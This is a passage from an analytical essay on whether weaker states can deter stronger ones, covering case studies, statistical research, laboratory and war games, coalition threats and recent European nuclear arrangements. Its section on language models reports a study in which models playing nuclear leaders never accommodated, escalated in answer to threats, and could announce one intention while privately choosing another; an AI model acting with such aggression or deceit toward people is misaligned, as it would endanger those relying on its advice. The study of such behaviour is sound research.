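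Taiwan may not need explosives to make TSMC's chip factories useless to an invader. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. If Chinese leaders believe this, a threat to blow up the factories adds little. If they don't, the threat will deter them only if they believe Taiwan would carry it out, and Taiwan's government has given them reason for doubt. When the idea was discussed in Washington in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up Taiwanese facilities. Triggering the explosives automatically would remove that doubt, but a false alarm could then destroy the country's most valuable industry.

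### Why some of these threats failed

The cases in which an attacker had to decide differ on four points that matter to the attacker's sum.

| Case | Survival of the means | Speed and certainty of the damage | Attacker's defences | Change in the prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1994 | Untested | Fast, but of unknown size | Weaker counter-fire than today | Fell when the North agreed to freeze its reactor | No attack |
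| Hezbollah, 2024 | Poor, by Israeli estimates | Slow and limited | Strong | Rose after October 2023 | Attack |
| Iran, June 2025 | About half of the launchers, by Israeli estimates | Limited, over twelve days | Strong | Rose as Iran's allies weakened | Attack |
| Iran, 2026 | At least half of the missiles | Slow but very large | Strong over cities, weak in the strait | Rose with hopes of toppling the government | Attack |
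| Switzerland, 1940–45 | Untested | Immediate, if the charges worked | Surprise seizure only | Stayed small while trains ran | No attack |

The survival of the weaker side's force greatly affected how much damage followed an attack, but had less effect on whether the attack came. Iran kept far more of its force than Hezbollah did, yet both were attacked. In the two cases without an attack, the stronger side could get much of what it wanted peacefully. The United States got a frozen reactor, and Germany got its freight. Before their attacks, Israel in 2024 and Israel and the United States in 2026 had come to see waiting as dangerous. These are only five cases, and the two apparent successes have other possible explanations, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

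States also weaken their non-nuclear threats by repeatedly carrying them out on a small scale. Each limited barrage from Hezbollah or Iran gave Israel practice in stopping the next one and evidence that it could live with the damage. North Korea has not shelled Seoul since the armistice of 1953, and its artillery has kept a reputation that may be exaggerated. But holding a threat in reserve does not always make it more convincing. Iran had never closed the Strait of Hormuz before 2026, and its enemies seem to have concluded that it never would.

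## What statistics and experiments show

Five cases with rival explanations cannot show how much difference a threat of unacceptable damage makes. To estimate this, political scientists have used records of hundreds of disputes to compare states that could threaten such damage with states that could not. Experimenters have also put people, and more recently computer programs, into artificial conflicts where the experimenter can change one thing at a time.

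Several of the best-known statistical studies measure compellence, although people often cite them in arguments about deterrence. A nuclear force that cannot make a neighbour hand over a province may still stop that neighbour from invading. So a poor record at compellence is not evidence that small forces fail to deter.

### The missing successes

A threat that works prevents the crisis in which researchers would have looked for evidence of it. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, strong states consider attacking 100 weak ones, half of which can convincingly threaten unacceptable damage.

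| | Weak states with a convincing threat | Weak states without one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state considers attacking | 50 | 50 |
| It goes ahead, and a crisis follows | 5 | 40 |
| The weak state loses | 4 | 30 |
| Share of crises lost | 80% | 75% |
| Share of all cases lost | 8% | 60% |

Threatening damage cut the number of defeats from 30 to 4, but a researcher who collected only the 45 crises would conclude that threats don't help weak states. The five governments that went ahead despite a convincing threat were unusual because they wanted the prize very badly or were sure that the weak state was bluffing. Such governments are hard to stop once a crisis has begun.

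A selection effect distorts studies of deterrence, as the American political scientist James Fearon explained in articles published in 1994 and 2002. A government that starts a crisis has already considered what it can see, such as the size of its opponent's arsenal, and decided to go ahead anyway. The outcome then depends largely on what it could not see, such as the opponent's resolve. Arsenals may therefore seem to have little effect on crises even if they prevented most of the crises that might have happened.

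Researchers can avoid this problem by studying every pair of states in every year, whether or not the two had a crisis. But most pairs have no reason to fight, so deterrence does not explain most of their peaceful years. Judging whether a state meant to attack is also difficult. In 1984 Paul Huth and Bruce Russett listed 54 cases since 1900 in which one state had tried to deter an imminent attack on another. Lebow and Stein rechecked the list in 1990 and rejected most of it, often because they found no good evidence that the supposed attacker had meant to attack.

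### Do nuclear weapons make war less likely?

A 2009 statistical study by Robert Rauchhaus implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other than two states without nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reran the analysis with other methods and found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. In an earlier account of the work, Bell and Miller (2013) attributed the 2.7 million figure to a computational error.

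Wars are so rare that a group of states can easily avoid them by luck. Suppose an ordinary pair of rivals has a one in a thousand chance of going to war each year, and the records cover a combined 400 years of relations between nuclear-armed pairs. Even if nuclear weapons had no effect, there would be a 67 per cent chance of finding no war at all. Bell and Miller did not detect a deterrent effect, but with so few wars they could have missed a large one. They accept that nuclear weapons may still deter particular kinds of war, such as wars of conquest, the kind that mattered most to France.

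Bell and Miller found that pairs of states in which only one had nuclear weapons had more low-level conflict but not more wars. They think that states acquire wider interests once they have the bomb and start disputes with countries they had not fought before. They found little sign that weak states rely on nuclear weapons to protect them while they attack stronger ones, although Pakistan's incursion at Kargil in 1999 looks like an exception.

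Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, objected to two of their choices. They included all pairs of states, even those with no prospect of fighting, and they pooled all the observations, which can confuse the effect of nuclear weapons with other differences between the pairs. Using methods that allow for such differences, Suh found a much less reliable emboldening effect and a robust deterrent effect. A reasonable change of method can therefore reverse the practical lesson.

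Researchers also disagree about the stability-instability paradox, the idea that safety from major war makes smaller fights more likely. Bell and Miller found little evidence of it after accounting for how often two states had clashed before they acquired nuclear weapons. But Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, found that a move from nuclear instability to nuclear stability was associated with a 950 per cent rise in the chance of a militarised dispute, so a pair of states with a 1 per cent chance would then have a 10.5 per cent chance. Such disputes can be as minor as a navy seizing a fishing boat. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Bell and Miller tested whether both states had nuclear weapons, while Trager tested whether the nuclear relationship was stable.

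The usual records may omit some conflicts between nuclear powers because these states fight through proxies. Atwell and Logan (2026) added indirect conflicts to the data in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to have them. This fits the pattern in South Asia better than Bell and Miller's result does, although researchers have to decide how much support a government must give a militia before the militia's attack counts as a conflict between governments.

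### A posture of early use

Most of these studies treat every nuclear state alike. Narang (2013), in *What Does it Take to Deter?*, called this an "existential bias" and asked whether conventional attacks on a nuclear state depend on how it plans to use its weapons. He sorted the regional powers, meaning the nuclear states other than the two superpowers, into three postures. A state with a catalytic posture, as he judged South Africa's to be, uses its few weapons to bring in a powerful friend. A state with an assured retaliation posture, such as China or India, relies on its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. A state with an asymmetric escalation posture, such as France or Pakistan, plans to use nuclear weapons early in a conflict.

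Narang compared how often states with each nuclear posture became involved in armed conflicts of different intensities. He found that only asymmetric escalation deterred conventional attack; possessing nuclear weapons or a secure second-strike capability was not enough.

The reason may be that attackers weigh the chance of retaliation as well as the damage it would do. Suppose that nuclear retaliation would do an attacker 1,000 units of damage and a strip of border territory is worth 50. If the defender has said that it will use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack, the attacker may put the chance of retaliation for a land grab at 1 per cent. The expected loss is then 10, so the attack is worthwhile. If the defender has an equally destructive arsenal but keeps short-range weapons near the border, with orders to use them early, the chance might be 10 per cent and the expected loss 100,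 which is more than the territory is worth.

The chief weakness of Narang's study is that few countries have adopted the posture he found effective. Pakistan adopted it in 1998, so a study published in 2013 could include at most 15 years of its history. France provides far more years of data, but it was behind or inside NATO throughout. States also choose their postures to suit their circumstances, so no statistical method can fully separate the effect of French plans from the effect of having West Germany and an American army between France and the Soviet bloc.

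In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 7-17*, reviewers of the book in which Narang developed the argument disagreed about how good his statistics were. Narang worried about the "disturbing policy implications" if he was right, because other states might copy a posture that makes accidental nuclear use more likely. His result is still the most relevant statistical evidence on weak states deterring strong ones, because it concerns deterrence and separates the threat from merely having weapons.

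### Who gives way in a crisis

If a small arsenal is enough to deter, having more warheads than the other side should not matter much. Kroenig (2013) tested this in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, using 20 nuclear crises since 1945. He counted each pair of opponents once from each side, which gave 52 observations, and recorded whether each state achieved its basic goals. States with more warheads than their opponents did so about half the time, and states with fewer did so about one time in six. He argued that a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war will run more risk of one, as Powell's formula also implies.

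The 52 observations come from 20 crises, and one side's victory is usually the other's defeat, so they contain much less information than 52 independent cases would. The United States also had more warheads than its opponent in many of these crises, so its wealth, alliances and conventional forces may account for some of the victories. A state could win either by keeping what it had or by gaining something new, so the results mix deterrence with compellence.

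Even if Kroenig is right about crises, weaker nuclear states may have prevented many other crises. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* examines whether having more warheads keeps an opponent from starting a crisis, which is closer to the question of deterrence. Its results count against the view that superiority matters. Higgins, Dezzani Huff and Strezhnev also disagreed with Kroenig in *Survivability Not Superiority*. France sought survivability through its submarines.

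In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied only compellence, asking whether nuclear states are better than others at forcing an adversary to change its behaviour. They examined 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001 and counted a threat as successful if the target met the demands before the challenger used force. According to Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their later book, nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other states 32 per cent. Nuclear states did no better against targets that had no nuclear weapons.

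Only ten threats by nuclear states succeeded, which implies they made about 50 threats. With so few cases, a gap of 12 percentage points would appear by chance about one time in ten even if nuclear weapons made no difference. The figures are therefore better evidence that nuclear weapons help little with compellence than that they hinder it. The definition of success also excludes cases where the target gave in after some bombing.

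Kroenig's study and Sechser and Fuhrmann's cover different events, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Kroenig compared nuclear powers with each other, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear powers with all other states. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, notes that statistical studies of nuclear superiority have given conflicting results. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes the conflict to large differences between kinds of nuclear crisis, which make the findings depend on which cases researchers choose and how they code them.

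Selection affects compellence too. A target that is sure to lose may give in before anyone makes an open threat, so the easiest successes never enter the data. Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that both sides in the debate have drawn unwarranted conclusions because most studies neglect this. When the parties can see a crisis coming, those that stay in tend to be well matched, and their arsenals don't predict who will win. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, they separate such crises from surprise threats, which give the target no chance to withdraw beforehand.

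### Goliath's curse

States usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents, who often refuse to comply. Todd Sechser's 2010 article *Goliath's Curse* suggests that weak states refuse because giving in may earn them a reputation for doing so, and a powerful neighbour is well placed to make further demands.

As in the earlier blackmail example, a victim that expects more demands has more reason to refuse the first. The strong state could offer something in return or ask for less, but it does not know how much the weak state fears later demands. Sechser argued that the strong state will therefore often offer too little, and that this problem gets worse as its power grows.

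He tested the argument on more than 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, measuring whether the target complied. Greater military power did not make a challenger's threats more successful in the way one would expect. The main weakness of the test is that powerful states may also make larger demands, so a country that refuses to change its government may care about the demand itself and not about its reputation.

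Sechser's argument shows why a weak state may refuse to yield even when it cannot win, and its resistance makes conquest more damaging for the strong state. The argument doesn't show that expecting such resistance deters strong states from attacking. If they reliably foresaw it, they would make fewer demands that are bound to be refused.

### Punishing at one's own expense

Laboratory games can show whether people will accept a loss to punish someone more powerful, and whether the powerful person expects it. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced in 1982, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. In many later experiments, people refused offers of less than a fifth of the sum about half the time, although a player who cared only about money would accept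 any amount.

Suppose a proposer knows that the other player will always accept 40 out of 100, which leaves him 60. If he offers 10 instead, he keeps 90 when the other accepts and nothing when he refuses. The lower offer is worth making only if the chance of refusal is below one in three. Most proposers offer between 40 and 50 per cent. When Robert Forsythe and colleagues took away the power to refuse in a 1994 experiment, people gave much less, so fairness alone did not explain the generous offers.

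Ronald Bosman and Frans van Winden tested a threat closer to Switzerland's threat to blow up its tunnels. In their power-to-take game, published in 2002, one player decides what share of another's earnings to take, and the other can destroy any part of those earnings before the taker collects. Takers claimed more than half on average, and about a fifth of their victims destroyed some or all of the money. The victims' power to destroy the money did not deter most takers.

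Two other experiments bear on Aron's doubt about whether a president would fire. In a 2011 experiment, Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in poor Indian villages with sums worth up to several months' pay. At the highest stakes, almost nobody refused even a small share. In a 2008 experiment, Nikos Nikiforakis let players pay to punish others who had not contributed to a common fund, then let the punished players strike back. People became much less willing to punish, and cooperation broke down. French retaliation would have ruined France and invited a Soviet reply, so both results suggest that r is lower for a nuclear threat than the willingness to punish seen in ordinary laboratory games.

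In these experiments, small groups of volunteers played games for money. None of the players had been invaded, and anger or duty might make a government more willing to retaliate than a villager who would lose half a year's wages by doing so.

### Voters and officials

Survey experiments use more realistic situations but measure only opinions. In a 2017 study, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described to Americans an imaginary war with Iran, in which the United States could either continue an invasion that would kill about 20,000 of its soldiers or use a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city. About 60 per cent approved of the nuclear attack even when told it would kill two million civilians. The public may therefore restrain nuclear use less than strategists had assumed. But Iran could not reply with nuclear weapons in this scenario, so the results show very little about whether Americans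 would approve of an attack that risked nuclear retaliation.

Gallois wanted retaliation to be automatic. In other survey experiments, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave less to human control, which agrees with the formal models.

War games let researchers see how people with relevant experience decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In a 2018 article, Reid Pauly examined American political-military games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the players, many of them officials and officers, were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In Proud Prophet, a secret 1983 game in which the American defence secretary took part, limited nuclear strikes grew into a general nuclear war. Paul Bracken later wrote that the simulated war killed half a billion people.

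Exercises held by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested a different outcome. CNAS (2024) concluded that the two sides in an Indo-Pacific war might keep exchanging tactical nuclear strikes without escalating to general nuclear war, partly because of the region's geography and targets. The participants also disagreed strongly about nuclear retaliation. If they cannot agree on whether to retaliate, an enemy can hardly be certain either, which gives some support to the argument that a small chance of retaliation is always present. But each game is a single run of a scenario its designers wrote, and players who know that nobody will die may be bolder or more careless than they would be in office.

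### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers can use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to simulate the same crisis many times. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. One state had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who tolerated risk. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

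On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, publicly announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described to the models in words, without a numbered scale. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action had changed knew about the accident.

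The models never chose to accommodate an opponent or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. Conflict grew faster when both sides' threats were credible. The models rarely launched all-out nuclear attacks, but they showed little of the reluctance to use any nuclear weapons that Pauly found in officials.

The results also depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. Claude won every open-ended game against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. A model that looks passive in one test may therefore attack in another, which matters to any defence ministry that wants to use one for advice. There were only 21 games, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

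The study is weak evidence about governments. The models had no cities or voters to lose, and their training text very probably included Schelling and the other strategists whose theories Payne was testing, so a model that reasons like Schelling may be repeating him. Every game also ended with a winner, whereas real governments often settle for an outcome that both sides can call a success. Because each game began in a crisis, Payne could not observe cases where a threat would have prevented one.

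Direct comparisons with people are another reason for caution. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models and national security experts responded to the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. He says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario, and did not properly account for differences between opponents. He argues that such simulations are useful to strategists only if researchers first calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

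### Where the findings agree and conflict

Statistics and experiments agree most clearly that compellence often fails. Most of the threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data failed, the weak states in Sechser's study often refused strong ones, and the language models usually answered threats by escalating. People in ultimatum games also refused bad offers at their own expense. A strong party that expects a weaker one to give in because resistance is irrational will often be wrong.

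Experiments and statistics conflict about deterrence. In the ultimatum game, the power to punish clearly changes how the stronger player behaves, while Bell and Miller could not find that nuclear weapons made war less likely. Much of this difference could arise because wars are rare and successful deterrence is missing from the data. It could also arise because a player who refuses an offer loses a few coins and faces no revenge, whereas a state that uses nuclear weapons may be destroyed.

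Narang's finding on early use is also hard to reconcile with the experiments in which people stopped punishing once it became expensive. If attackers expected leaders to do the same, Pakistan's posture should not deter an invasion. Either attackers expect a government facing conquest to act differently from a villager who would lose a large sum by punishing, or even a small chance of retaliation deters them because the damage would be so great. Narang's data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and no experiment can ethically reproduce the stakes.

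## Threats made by a coalition of weaker powers

In the ultimatum game, one player decides whether to punish a bad offer. An attacker threatened by several weaker powers has to guess what each of them will do. This can help the coalition because more governments might retaliate, but it can also hurt the coalition because each government may hope that another will retaliate instead.

### Several centres of decision

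In the 1960s, General Beaufre argued that an alliance of several nuclear powers would deter Moscow better than one in which a single nuclear power protected everyone else. Soviet leaders might convince themselves that a reasonable American president would not risk his own cities for Europe, but they would also have to predict what a French president would do. In his chapter of Sokolski's *Getting MAD* (2004), Tertrais quotes Beaufre's claim that the French force gave the American threat "the atom of credibility that it lacked".

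Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 units to the attacker and that retaliation would do 1,000 units of damage, so the break-even probability is 10 per cent. A single ally with a 5 per cent chance of retaliating does not deter him, because his expected loss is only 50. If n allies decide independently, and each has a probability q of retaliating, the chance that at least one does is

r = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

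With two such allies, the chance that at least one carries out its threat is 9.75 per cent, which is just too low to deter the attack. With three it is about 14 per cent, and with five it is about 23 per cent, for an expected loss of 226. Five governments can therefore deter an attack that none of them could deter alone, even though each is almost certainly bluffing.

This result depends on each ally being able to do 1,000 units of damage by itself. If each of the five can do only 200 units, the attacker's expected loss is 5 × 5 per cent × 200, or 50, the same as with one ally. The result is therefore more relevant to allies like Britain and France, which can each threaten enormous damage on their own, than to an ally that contributes only a radar station.

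The five decisions must also be independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an attack makes all five allied governments angry enough to consider retaliating, and each then has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. If the attack doesn't make them that angry, none of them retaliates. Each ally still has a 5 per cent chance of retaliating, but the chance that at least one does is now only 9.7 per cent, and the attack is worthwhile again. Real allies share intelligence, read the same news and call each other in a crisis, so their decisions are probably far from independent.

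Several nuclear forces are also harder to destroy than one. Hoell (2026), in *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking*, points out that even a successful strike on one ally's weapons would leave another ally able to retaliate. If an enemy has a 20 per cent chance of finding the one British submarine on patrol, and the same chance of finding a French one, it has only a 4 per cent chance of finding both, unless the same new sensor can detect both.

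NATO accepted part of Beaufre's argument in June 1974. In their Ottawa declaration, its members described the British and French nuclear forces as "capable of playing a deterrent role of their own" and as strengthening the deterrence of the whole alliance (NATO 1974). They also called the American nuclear contribution indispensable. According to Hoell, they did not explicitly endorse the idea that separate centres of decision complicate an adversary's calculations until the Warsaw summit of 2016.

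There is little evidence that Soviet leaders saw it this way. Hoell notes that Soviet commentators repeatedly warned France that using its force would bring massive retaliation, and he takes this as a grudging admission that the force mattered. But he also cites a 1965 RAND study by Thomas Wolfe that suggests the warnings were meant for the French public. British officials argued for decades that Moscow had to take a separate European decision into account, but they were also defending the budget for their own submarines.

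The case is weaker still without the United States. While the United States backed Britain and France, a Soviet strike on them would have left most of the West's weapons untouched. Hoell argues that without American backing, small forces in small countries become tempting targets for a first strike. He still thinks they would create enough uncertainty to deter to some extent, though at growing expense.

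### France as a trigger

Some French strategists thought France could act as a trigger, or detonator, for American nuclear weapons. Tertrais describes two versions of this idea. Beaufre and Aron held the milder one, that the existence of French weapons helped prevent war in Europe by making any such war more likely to become nuclear. De Gaulle held the stronger one. He privately believed that if deterrence failed, France could force the United States into a nuclear war by firing first, and he called the French force "the starter". Beaufre rejected this version, and Prime Minister Michel Debré denied that it had any official standing.

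De Gaulle told General de Boissieu, who was about to become head of the army, how the trigger would work. He said the French army was NATO's only strategic reserve in Europe, and that once it had tactical nuclear weapons, it would counterattack with their support. Allied commanders who needed its help would then have to decide to use their own nuclear weapons beforehand or at the same time.

In the earlier example of the mid-1960s force, Soviet leaders saw a 30 per cent chance of a French strike and an expected loss of 90 units, which was not quite enough to deter them. Suppose they also see a 10 per cent chance that a French strike will lead to an American one that does 5,000 units of damage. Even that small chance adds 30 per cent × 10 per cent × 5,000, or 150 units, which more than doubles the expected loss, to 240.

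The United States would have had every reason to prevent a French nuclear strike from drawing it into a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. An American president could have told Moscow at once that he had nothing to do with the French missiles. The idea that France could draw the Americans in is still somewhat plausible, because Soviet commanders might not have believed him, or might already have fired at American bases. However, the more openly France relied on this threat, the more reason Washington had to oppose the French force or to keep its distance in a crisis. France built its own weapons because it doubted that the Americans would fight a nuclear war for Europe, so it was odd to rely on those weapons to make them do so.

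### When each member waits for another

In the calculation for five allies, each was assumed to be as likely to retaliate in a group as alone. This is doubtful, because retaliating harms the member that does it, while every member benefits if it stops the attacker from going further.

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this problem as a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide something the whole group wants. Each player would rather someone else volunteered, but if nobody does, they all lose. Diekmann compares this with the "diffusion of responsibility" among bystanders, who may each leave it to the others to help a victim.

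Suppose each of n members gains b if at least one of them retaliates, and that retaliating costs a member c, which is less than b. They decide at the same time, and each retaliates with probability p. A member who retaliates is sure to end up with b − c. One who waits gets b unless all the other n − 1 members also wait, so its expected result is b × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]. In equilibrium the two must be equal, because otherwise every member would choose whichever was better. This gives

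(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

The chance that all n members wait is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals (c/b) raised to the power n/(n − 1). The results below are for a cost that is half the benefit.

| Members | Chance that a given member retaliates | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

A state on its own would certainly retaliate, because the benefit of retaliating is twice the cost. With two members, each may hold back in the hope that the other will retaliate, and there is a 25 per cent chance that neither does. As the group grows, the chance that nobody retaliates approaches 50 per cent. *Let George Do It* makes the general point that, in this model, the chance that nobody acts is higher in larger groups.

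Whether free-riding ruins a coalition's threat depends on how much damage the coalition can threaten. A coalition of ten still retaliates 54 per cent of the time, so a threat of 1,000 units easily protects a prize worth 100. A threat of only 180 units, as might be made with tariffs, still deters the attacker if the coalition has two members, because they retaliate 75 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 135. With ten members the expected loss falls to about 97, and the attacker goes ahead. Free-riding is therefore a greater danger to economic coalitions than to nuclear ones, as long as at least one member would find nuclear retaliation worthwhile.

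That last condition may not hold. If retaliation means national suicide, c is larger than b and the equilibrium is for every member to wait, however many there are. A nuclear coalition would then have to rely on the same things as a single nuclear state, such as an enemy's fear that one of its governments would rather be destroyed than conquered, or that events will get out of control. Having more governments in the coalition might strengthen both fears.

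The model may also exaggerate how much size harms a coalition. In laboratory versions of the game, people in large groups have not consistently volunteered less often than the equilibrium predicts for small groups. The game also has equilibria in which one member always acts and the rest always wait. Unlike strangers at an accident, governments have years to agree on which of them will act, although each would prefer that another did.

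### How a stronger power can divide a coalition

A strong state can persuade members to stay out of the fight by offering, for example, cheap gas, arms sales or a promise to leave them alone. How well this works depends on how the coalition makes decisions. In the example with five independent allies, the attacker has to buy off four of them to bring its expected loss down to 50, so it can spend at most 12.5 units on each. But if all five have to agree before any of them retaliates, it needs to buy off only one. The European Union requires unanimity for foreign policy sanctions, and Hungary has repeatedly used its veto to delay or weaken measures against Russia.

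A stronger power can also attack the members one at a time. Suppose the prize of 100 consists of five countries worth 20 each, and retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000. If the stronger power attacks all five at once, they may well resist together. If it attacks one, the other four have less at stake, and the chance of retaliation might be only 1 per cent. Its expected loss is then 10 for a gain of 20. By repeating this five times, it can take the whole prize for an expected loss of about 50. The members can prevent this only by treating the first attack as an attack on all of them, even though at that point they have the most to lose by fighting and can still hope to be spared.

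Small or deniable attacks are even harder for a coalition to answer. A government that finds a severed seabed cable has to decide who cut it before responding, and a coalition also has to persuade every member. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) points out that most modern conflict takes place below the nuclear threshold, and that European countries lack the ammunition and air defences to deal with it. Adding nuclear powers to a coalition does not fix these shortages.

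### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for the volunteer's dilemma is to name one member as the retaliator, so that nobody can wait for anybody else to act. But the strong state then needs to frighten or bribe only that member, and the probability of retaliation falls to the probability that this member would retaliate alone. The other members must also accept the consequences of its decisions. Hoell asks how Europeans would agree on a French nuclear warning shot in a war near or on an ally's territory. The French president might think the shot necessary to save Germany, while the German government might not want a nuclear explosion on German soil.

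A coalition can also adopt automatic rules, under which it retaliates unless its members agree to stop, so a reluctant member can no longer block the response just by delaying. But the coalition loses some of its ability to bargain, and it may punish an attack that was an accident or that the attacker is about to call off. An attacker that knows the rules can also stop just short of what would trigger retaliation.

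Members can also share the losses from retaliating. If ten countries split them equally, whichever of them retaliates, no country saves anything by waiting for another to act. Partial sharing also helps. If a fund that the members have already paid into covers four-fifths of the losses, the retaliator's own loss drops from a half to a tenth of the benefit, and the chance that none of the ten acts falls from 46 to about 8 per cent. But contributors will want some control over when a member may draw on the fund, which can bring back the need for agreement. Sharing also works only for losses that money can replace. Germany could compensate French winegrowers for a tariff, but it could not make up for deaths in Lyon.

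### Northwood and forward deterrence

Britain and France tried to keep their nuclear decisions independent while promising to act together. In July 2025 President Macron and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, agreed on a joint statement on nuclear policy. The UK government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025) states that the two forces are independent but "can be coordinated", and that "there is no extreme threat to Europe ..." by both countries. A statement to the UK Parliament presented both points as new. Since 1995 the two governments had said only that they could not imagine a threat to the vital interests of one country that did not also threaten those of the other.

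The promise by France and the UK that both will respond addresses the volunteer's dilemma, because neither can then easily wait for the other to act. Deterrence would be weaker if each country came to believe that it needed the other's consent to act, because an attacker would then have to intimidate only one of them. The two governments avoided this by keeping their forces independent. They also left the response unspecified. *France, UK to Coordinate on Nuclear Deterrence*, from the Polish research institute PISM, stresses that the promise does not make nuclear use automatic, and Hoell notes that it does not even say that the response would be nuclear.

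The declaration has had some practical results. A new Nuclear Steering Group, led by the French presidency and the British Cabinet Office, met for the first time in December 2025. CSIS's *Northwood Declaration* reports that British observers attended Poker, France's exercise for nuclear air raids, around the same time. The declaration also added to the growing number of defence agreements between pairs of European countries. IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025) lists French treaties with Germany, Greece and Poland, and a British one with Germany.

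It is too early to say whether any of this has deterred Russia, which had not attacked a NATO country before July 2025 and has not done so since. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Moscow denied aiming them at Poland. If the flight was deliberate, it was the kind of small test that a promise to answer "extreme" threats does not cover.

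The forward deterrence that Macron announced in March 2026 gives other countries a larger role. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) lists Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden as partners. They can take part in French nuclear exercises, and France may fly its nuclear-capable Rafale aircraft over their territory or temporarily base them there. Germany is due to join the exercises first and has its own nuclear steering group with France. In return, according to CSIS, France wants its partners to contribute early warning, air defence and long-range conventional missiles, which would help Europe fight longer without using nuclear weapons.

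France shares neither nuclear planning nor nuclear decisions with its seven partners, so the decision to retaliate would be France's alone, and the partners do not add seven more chances of retaliation. If Russian leaders saw a 5 per cent chance that France would use nuclear weapons to defend Poland, the new arrangements could help deter them only by raising that chance. Basing French aircraft in Poland might raise it, because an attack on their base would kill French airmen. But France could fly the aircraft home at the start of a crisis, and Moscow might take their departure as a sign that France did not intend to fight.

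Fayet (Ifri, 2026) thinks that Macron's refusal to give a rigid guarantee may limit the reach of forward deterrence, although the allies had not objected when she wrote. The limit seems real, because a French president with complete freedom to decide could choose to do nothing, and the seven partners must plan for a successor whom French voters will choose in 2027.

France could also need a larger force to protect more people. The old French reasoning was that France should be able to kill as many people as it stood to lose. Hoell calculates that, by this standard, a guarantee covering Germany would require France to be able to kill 152 million Russians. He offers the figure to illustrate the problem, not as a recommendation. Conquering France and Germany would be worth more to Russia than conquering only one of them, but nothing suggests that the gain would rise in proportion to population.

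By Beaufre's logic, a Polish bomb would make an attack riskier for Russia by adding another independent centre of decision. French policy aims to prevent Poland from building one. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, had already spoken about acquiring nuclear weapons, and Chatham House sees forward deterrence partly as a way to discourage new national programmes. A new nuclear state would be most vulnerable while building its first weapons, and other states might copy it. Hoell weighs these dangers and concludes that strengthening the American guarantee is the least bad option.

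### Tariffs over Greenland

Economic coalitions provide a more direct test, because governments carry out economic threats much more often than nuclear ones. The European Union designed its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, for economic pressure on one member at a time. In 2021, for example, China blocked Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name. The law allows the EU to respond to such pressure with tariffs and with limits on investment, services, public contracts and intellectual property.

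No single country can veto the response. The member governments decide by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 countries and 65 per cent of the EU's population, so an outside power has to win over several governments to block it. The disadvantage is that the process can be slow. The European Commission has up to four months to examine a case, the governments then have about two more months to decide whether it amounts to coercion, and the EU must try to negotiate before it retaliates.

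In January 2026 President Trump was again demanding that Denmark give up Greenland, and he had not ruled out force. Denmark and several allies sent small groups of soldiers to the island. On 17 January Trump announced a 10 per cent tariff on goods from eight countries that had taken part: Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain. It was to begin on 1 February, rise to 25 per cent in June and stay until the United States had an agreement to buy Greenland. Punishing the countries that had sent soldiers gave others a reason not to join them.

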